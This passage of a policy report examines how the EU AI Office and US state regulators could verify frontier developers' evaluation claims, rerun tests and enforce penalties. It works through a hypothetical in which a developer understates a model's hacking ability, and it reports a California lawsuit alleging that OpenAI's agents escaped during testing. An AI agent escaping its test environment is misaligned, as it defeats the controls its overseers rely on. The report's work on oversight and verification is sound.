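| California's Office of Emergency Services | December 2026 | Not public for AI work | Not public for AI work | Presumably the state budget | No sign of it |
| Illinois' Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | December 2026 | Not public for AI work | Not public for AI work | A charge on large developers | No sign of it; most of its law takes effect in January 2027 |

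The three state bodies mainly receive documents, so they need staff who can tell a good evaluation summary from a poor one, but they may not need engineers who can run a frontier model. New York's office must also publish annual reports, according to GovTech's *New York's New AI Law Creates Oversight Office, Standards*. Without technical staff, the office could do little more in those reports than repeat what developers had told it.

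Some in Washington support giving the US center more money. The White House requested $27 million for fiscal year 2027. IFP estimates that $26 million would pay for basic evaluations and standards, and that the center would need $84 million to do everything in the administration's AI plan. Republican Jay Obernolte thinks it needs nearly $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

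Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that in June a House committee advanced his bill to write the center into law and authorise its funding. Even if the bill passes, Congress will have to provide the money separately. As part of that separate process, House members asked for full funding of the AI work of the center's parent agency in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026).

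The center also has leadership problems that more money wouldn't solve. It hired and fired a director within days in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Supporters told the Associated Press that the move could bring the center more influence and funding, while critics feared that the White House could alter or suppress the center's findings. The center no longer publishes its results, so outsiders would struggle to tell who was right.

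### Whether the EU can verify what developers declare

In an open letter of November 2026, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare about themselves. According to Uuk, this would cover providers' claims about how much computing they used and their evaluation results. Two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined the three organisations.

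The Commission doesn't appear to have answered the letter, but its public statements are more confident. Earlier in the year, Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. Pisonero Hernández reports that Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen pointed to the safety unit, support from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, and the coming powers to compel information and model access.

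Those powers would let the Commission obtain the copy of the model used in the cyber evaluation, but somebody would still have to run 1,000 attempts and explain any difference in the score, so the letter is more convincing on this point. Through its contracts and new posts, the Commission has begun to build the capacity the signatories want, but it hasn't yet shown publicly that it can check a frontier developer's result.

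Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calls the office significantly under-resourced and notes that qualified outside evaluators are even scarcer. He cites a recommendation from Pour Demain, and so not independent of the letter, for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Adding 40 people to the 71 in the two units would bring the total to 111, about 70 percent of that target.

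Even that comparison is generous, because some of these staff will presumably work on the AI systems that the office also supervises.

### Sharing the work and the cost

Regulators could pool their testing. One government would get a test harness working and share the code, so that others didn't have to pay engineers to repeat the work. Christoph notes that the EU, the US, the UK, Japan and South Korea already belong to a network that is developing common evaluation methods and documentation standards. Pooling would help smaller countries most. In 2025, Kai Zenner, a policy adviser in the European Parliament, described most EU member states as "almost broke" and losing their experts to technology companies that pay better.

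Confidentiality makes pooling difficult. An agreement that lets the UK institute test an unreleased model may not let it pass transcripts to the EU, and US export controls have delayed European access to one model. Pooling can also spread mistakes. If five regulators use the same faulty grading program, their matching scores will look like independent confirmation. So regulators should share infrastructure but write at least some tasks separately.

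Hiring experts by contract is faster than creating permanent posts, and it suits a regulator that needs a virologist for only part of the year. The main objection is that the few people who know the subject often work for developers too. SecureBio, for example, now advises the Commission on biological tests, reviews Anthropic's account of biological risk, and created the virology test that Anthropic uses. If the Commission wanted to check Anthropic's virology score, SecureBio's expertise would be a good reason to consult it, but its involvement with Anthropic and the test would be an equally good reason to consult someone else. Contractors also take their experience with them when they leave. The Commission should have its own engineers work beside them, so that it can still run the tests when the current contracts end.

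Fees could pay for permanent staff. The EU already charges very large online platforms up to 0.05 percent of their worldwide net income for supervision under the Digital Services Act. A similar cap would suit AI badly because a developer that made a loss would pay nothing, a problem that a fee on revenue would avoid. If 12 developers each had revenue of $500 million, the minimum for a "large frontier developer" in the US state laws, a fee of 0.05 percent of revenue would raise $3 million a year. The leading companies' revenue is far above the minimum, so the total would be much higher.

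Developers might object to paying for inspections whose cost they can't control, and critics might worry that a regulator would go easy on the companies that fund it. A fee fixed by law reduces both problems, since no company could withhold it after a bad result. Voluntary funding is riskier. The EPIC Act, a bill in Congress, would create a foundation through which companies and charities could support the US center's work, according to IFP. The foundation could fund fellowships without much difficulty, but a company that paid for tests of its own models could stop paying when it disliked the findings.

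### Choosing what to rerun

Suppose ten companies each send the AI Office two model reports a year, and each report covers four risks with five evaluations per risk. The office would receive 400 results a year. If each rerun took 30 person-weeks, ten of its engineers and specialists working only on reruns for about 46 weeks a year could rerun about 15 of them. A smaller regulator might manage one or two.

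The regulator should begin with results close to a threshold for extra safeguards, because a small error there could change the decision. It can measure how close a result is by dividing its distance from the threshold by the score's standard error. In the cyber evaluation, where the threshold is 60 percent, a score of 57 percent would be about one standard error away, and a score of 40 percent about six. If two results are equally close, the regulator should start with the one where a mistake could do more harm.

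This rule misses a developer that got a low score by making little effort, so the regulator should also pick results with weak records. Warning signs include missing settings, an old copy of the model, unexplained exclusions and a score that was still rising when the engineers stopped. A score of 40 percent that had been climbing by five points a day could deserve a rerun before a steady 55 percent. The regulator should first ask for whatever is missing, since a letter takes much less staff time than the 30 person-weeks for a rerun and may resolve the doubt.

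A random sample can include results that look safe and well documented. Without one, a developer could work out which results the regulator never checks and take less care with them. But if the regulator reran only four of 400 results at random, each would have a 1 percent chance of being chosen, which is a weak deterrent. The regulator could instead select 40 records at random, ask for the transcripts and regrade some of the attempts. If a developer had misreported ten results, the sample would have about a 65 percent chance of including at least one of them.

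The random sample also gives an estimate of how common errors are. If careful checks of 40 random records found no serious errors, the regulator could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 7 percent of all the results contained a serious error that those checks would catch. It couldn't draw that conclusion from rerunning suspicious results, which are more likely than average to be wrong.

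The Commission could also justify random document checks more easily than random reruns, because it can request the required documentation without first finding a fault in it. The three US state bodies have no clear power to demand raw transcripts, so for now they could use these rules only to decide which published claims to question.

A regulator can also rerun part of an evaluation. It could repeat 50 of the 200 cyber tasks, chosen at random, with five attempts each, and compare the result with the developer's score on the same 50. The standard error of the difference would be about 2 points, instead of 1 for a full rerun, so a gap of 5 points would still be unlikely to arise by chance. The computing bill would fall by three-quarters, but the engineers would still have to get the whole harness working. A regulator with few engineers would save more by choosing several evaluations that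 use the same harness.

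## What follows when a record does not hold up

A failed rerun doesn't automatically lead to a penalty. The European Commission can ask a developer to change or withdraw its model, and it can impose a fine, but evidence that justifies one step may not justify another. In the three US states with frontier AI laws, the attorney general has to sue to obtain a penalty.

Suppose the AI Office reruns the hypothetical cyber evaluation on the same copy of the model that the developer tested. With the developer's own harness, the model scores 52 percent instead of the reported 40, a gap far too large to be chance. With a limit of 500 commands per attempt instead of 100, it scores 70 percent. The developer had set its threshold for extra safeguards at 60 percent and released the model without them.

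### Requests for measures and binding commitments

The Commission would probably begin with talks. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office considers technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and may use its formal powers if the dialogues don't work.

The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists the measures that the Commission can request from a provider where "necessary and appropriate":

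- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and the appointment of EU representatives
- measures to reduce risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level
- restricting access to the model on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it

These requests are more forceful than they sound, because the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one.

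The list doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the duty to evaluate, so the Commission has no express power here to make the developer redo its evaluation, though it could ask the developer to correct its documentation. It could also request the extra safeguards that the developer had planned for models scoring 60 percent, but only on the basis of an evaluation under Article 92. A worrying score from ENISA, which tests models by agreement, wouldn't be enough.

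The developer can also propose safeguards during a structured dialogue. The Commission may then make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The developer might promise, for example, to limit hacking requests to vetted customers within two weeks. That would protect the public much sooner than a fine would, but the Commission might never decide whether the 40 percent figure was false.

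The Commission's history with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggests that fines will be uncommon. The Commission has reached preliminary findings of a violation in 20 cases but fined only three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. It fined AliExpress €550 million, Temu €200 million and X €120 million. It closed one case against Meta after the company promised changes such as making illegal content easier to report.

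### Keeping a model off the market before proceedings open

Under its Regulation 2026/1755, the European Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including one that keeps a model off the market. It must show an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one before a full investigation.

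The 70 percent score could help show urgency, especially if the model was about to go on sale. It wouldn't establish an infringement, because the Act doesn't ban models that are good at hacking. The Commission would also have to identify a duty that the developer had probably broken, such as the duty to reduce systemic risks.

A developer could challenge the legal basis of an interim order. Neither Article 93 nor Article 101 mentions interim measures, and an implementing regulation can't add to the Commission's powers under the Act. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it request a model's withdrawal, but that argument isn't fully convincing, because the regulation turns a request into an order. Article 101 also doesn't list disobeying an interim order as grounds for a fine, so the Commission might have to fine the developer for the underlying violation instead.

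The Act's preamble (reproduced in Springlex, 2024) gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation. That article normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority imposes a measure. In urgent cases the authority can act first, but it must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure.

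### From preliminary findings to a fine

To impose a fine, the Commission opens proceedings and sends the developer its preliminary findings. The developer has at least 21 days to reply in writing. Its reply can't exceed 50 pages, though supporting evidence can go in annexes. Three weeks is a short time to repeat the evaluation with 500 commands and analyse the results, so the developer would probably ask for an extension.

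The developer can see the Commission's file only after it receives the preliminary findings. It then gets every document the findings mention, with other parties' secrets removed. The developer's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the documents unredacted, but they can't share them with its staff. This arrangement would suit secret test questions, because an outside engineer could check whether the AI Office's hacking tasks were fair without showing them to the developer's own engineers, who might train the next model on them.

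The right of access excludes the Commission's internal documents, and it is unclear whether transcripts from the Commission's own test count as internal. The Commission should let the outside experts see them, because otherwise the developer couldn't properly respond to the 70 percent figure.

File access could discourage whistleblowers. Under the regulation, anyone who voluntarily gives the Commission documents for the proceedings agrees that others may be given access to them. If an engineer had supplied the results of the discarded runs, her files could reach the developer's outside lawyers. The Commission may withhold or redact documents in exceptional circumstances, and it should do so when a document would identify a current employee.

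The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine as 3 percent of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore pay up to €300 million. The Commission can impose a fine only if it finds that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. When setting a fine, it must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the violation and any commitments the developer has made, including those in the code of practice.

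### Which violations a rerun could prove

The Commission might suspect four different violations in the cyber case.

| Possible violation | What the rerun contributes | What else the Commission would need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False or incomplete information | The score of 52 percent makes the reported 40 hard to believe | The developer's answers to formal requests, plus logs and messages about the higher runs |
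| Refusal of access | Nothing, since the developer gave access | The access decision, its deadline and a log of failed connections |
| Inadequate evaluation | The score of 70 percent suggests that the limit of 100 commands hid much of the model's ability | Evidence that good evaluators already allowed more commands when the developer ran its test |
| Unmanaged risk | The model has a dangerous ability without its safeguards | Tests showing that the released model's safeguards fail, and evidence of a risk at EU level |

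Supplying incorrect information is the violation that the rerun comes closest to proving, but Article 101 seems to link it to requests under Article 91. If the 40 percent figure appeared only in a model report submitted under the code of practice, the Commission might have to treat it as a breach of the documentation duty instead. The rerun also can't show whether the developer was negligent. An email in which an engineer asked why the report left out the 52 percent run would be much better evidence of negligence.

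If the AI Office had rebuilt the test from the written record alone and got a different score, it would have weaker evidence, because the documentation might simply have been incomplete. Incomplete documentation could itself breach Article 53.

To prove that an evaluation was inadequate, the Commission has to compare it with the state of the art, which is the standard set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*. Reducing systemic risks is a separate duty, so a developer could run an excellent evaluation and still break the law by ignoring the result.

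The Commission has made a similar argument about risk assessment under the Digital Services Act. In preliminary findings against Meta, it said that the company hadn't adequately analysed how likely scam advertisements were to cause harm, or how severe the harm could be. The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules* reports that the Commission also cited evidence that the risk had barely changed across Meta's first four annual risk assessments. A single rerun can't show whether a risk has changed over several years.

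### How a developer would contest the finding

The developer would probably challenge the 70 percent result first, because the AI Office changed the harness to get it. It could argue that allowing 500 commands makes it a different test, and that the result doesn't make the developer's score false. That is a good defence against an accusation of false information, but a poor one against a request for more safeguards, because attackers can also let the model run 500 commands.

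The developer might also argue that the experts' elicitation was excessive because no real attacker could draw out the same ability. That argument would be persuasive if the experts had spent three months training the model further with access to its weights, but not if they had only changed one setting. The Commission should be able to show how much time, money and skill the result required, and that nobody gave the model hints about particular tasks.

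If the experts used a technique that didn't exist when the developer ran its test, the developer was hardly negligent in not using it. The Commission could still request safeguards, because Article 93 doesn't require the developer to be at fault.

An expert's past work for a rival would give the developer another argument. The developer can object when the Commission appoints the expert, and presumably again in its reply to the preliminary findings. The Commission would do best to have its own staff, or an expert with no such ties, repeat the test. A matching score would make bias a much less likely explanation for the result, though it wouldn't prove that the original expert was impartial.

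The developer has no general right to withhold trade secrets from the Commission. Article 78 of the Act, in the Future of Life Institute's text, requires the Commission to protect them, including source code. A dispute would more likely be about what the Commission passes on to others. The Commission can make the developer justify its claims for each document and supply a version without the secrets. If the developer doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as non-confidential. If the Commission rejects a claim, the developer has a week to object before disclosure, but the Commission can overrule the objection with a reasoned decision.

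The developer could also argue that the Act doesn't cover the copy tested two weeks before release. The Commission's view that the Act applies once a model escapes from testing and affects the EU market could lead to the first legal clashes with developers, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Commission could avoid much of the problem by repeating the test on the released model without its safeguards.

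A developer can appeal a fine to the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The risk of an increase should discourage weak appeals. In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice held that judges must check whether the Commission's evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, even where they allow the Commission some room for economic judgment. If judges applied the same standard to a rerun evaluation, the Commission would need to produce far more than a final score. A legal challenge doesn't automatically suspend a decision, so a developer challenging an interim order to keep its model off the market would have to comply unless a judge suspended the order.

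### Records the regulator should keep

Regulation 2026/1755 doesn't expressly require the Commission to keep records that would let others repeat its test. It would need them to defend its findings, especially if it had told the developer to switch off its logs. It should keep:

- a hash of the model file, or the version identifier and dates if it had only API access
- the exact tasks, harness code, prompts, tools and limits
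- every transcript from every run, including abandoned runs
- the grader's verdicts and the reason for each exclusion
- a dated list of changes to the prompts and settings, with the time each one took
- the test plan, written before the first run, including how large a gap would count as a contradiction

The Commission accuses the developer of choosing the lowest score, but without the abandoned runs, the developer could reply that the Commission chose the highest.

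Since the Commission can have up to ten years to impose a fine, plus any time in court, it should keep its records for at least that long. The records would be much less useful without the model, so the Commission should also try to make preserving the tested copy a condition of its access decision.

### The same case in California, New York and Illinois

Only the state attorney general can sue under the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and the penalty in each state depends on how severe the violation is. California's SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million per violation. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Illinois General Assembly adopted the same amounts as New York and also set penalties for failing to get the required audit.

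In the cyber case, New York's attorney general might allege that the developer misled the public about catastrophic risk and broke a promise in its framework to report every run. For a first offender, the maximum penalty for both violations would be $4 million, or about three and a half hours of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year.

The developer could defend the published score by showing that its statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The 52 percent rerun wouldn't defeat this defence by itself, but proof that managers knew about an earlier run with the same score probably would. The 70 percent result would help the state less, because the developer could argue that 100 commands had seemed a reasonable limit. The good-faith defence covers only statements, so it wouldn't excuse a broken framework commitment.

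None of the three laws lets officials order a developer to withdraw a model. Attorneys general can ask a court for wider remedies under older laws, as California has done.

### Fines, orders and settlements so far

News searches on 4 December 2026 found no reports of a fine under the AI Act. The most relevant case against a frontier developer is a pending lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November, about seven weeks after he served the company with an investigative subpoena.

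California Attorney General Bonta has sued OpenAI under the state's public nuisance and unfair competition laws. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The dispute is about how OpenAI ran its tests rather than about a score. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight but ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping.

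Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

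Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that California is also seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation. The total would depend on how the court counted violations. One misleading statement might cost OpenAI $2,500, but if the court counted a separate violation for each of 100,000 customers who relied on it, the maximum would be $250 million.

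US regulators have already acted over test results for more ordinary AI products. In 2025 the FTC finalised an order against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found the detector to be 53 percent accurate on general-purpose content. The order bars Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence and requires it to keep that evidence.

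In 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sells AI software to hospitals, over the company's claim that the software made severe errors less than once in 100,000 cases. Pieces denied breaking the law but agreed to rules on how it advertises such figures.

Both cases concerned products that allegedly worked less well than their makers had claimed. A regulator would find it harder to use these cases against a developer that understated its model's hacking ability, because the developer's customers got a more capable product than it had described. The regulator would have to show that the low score misled people about their safety.
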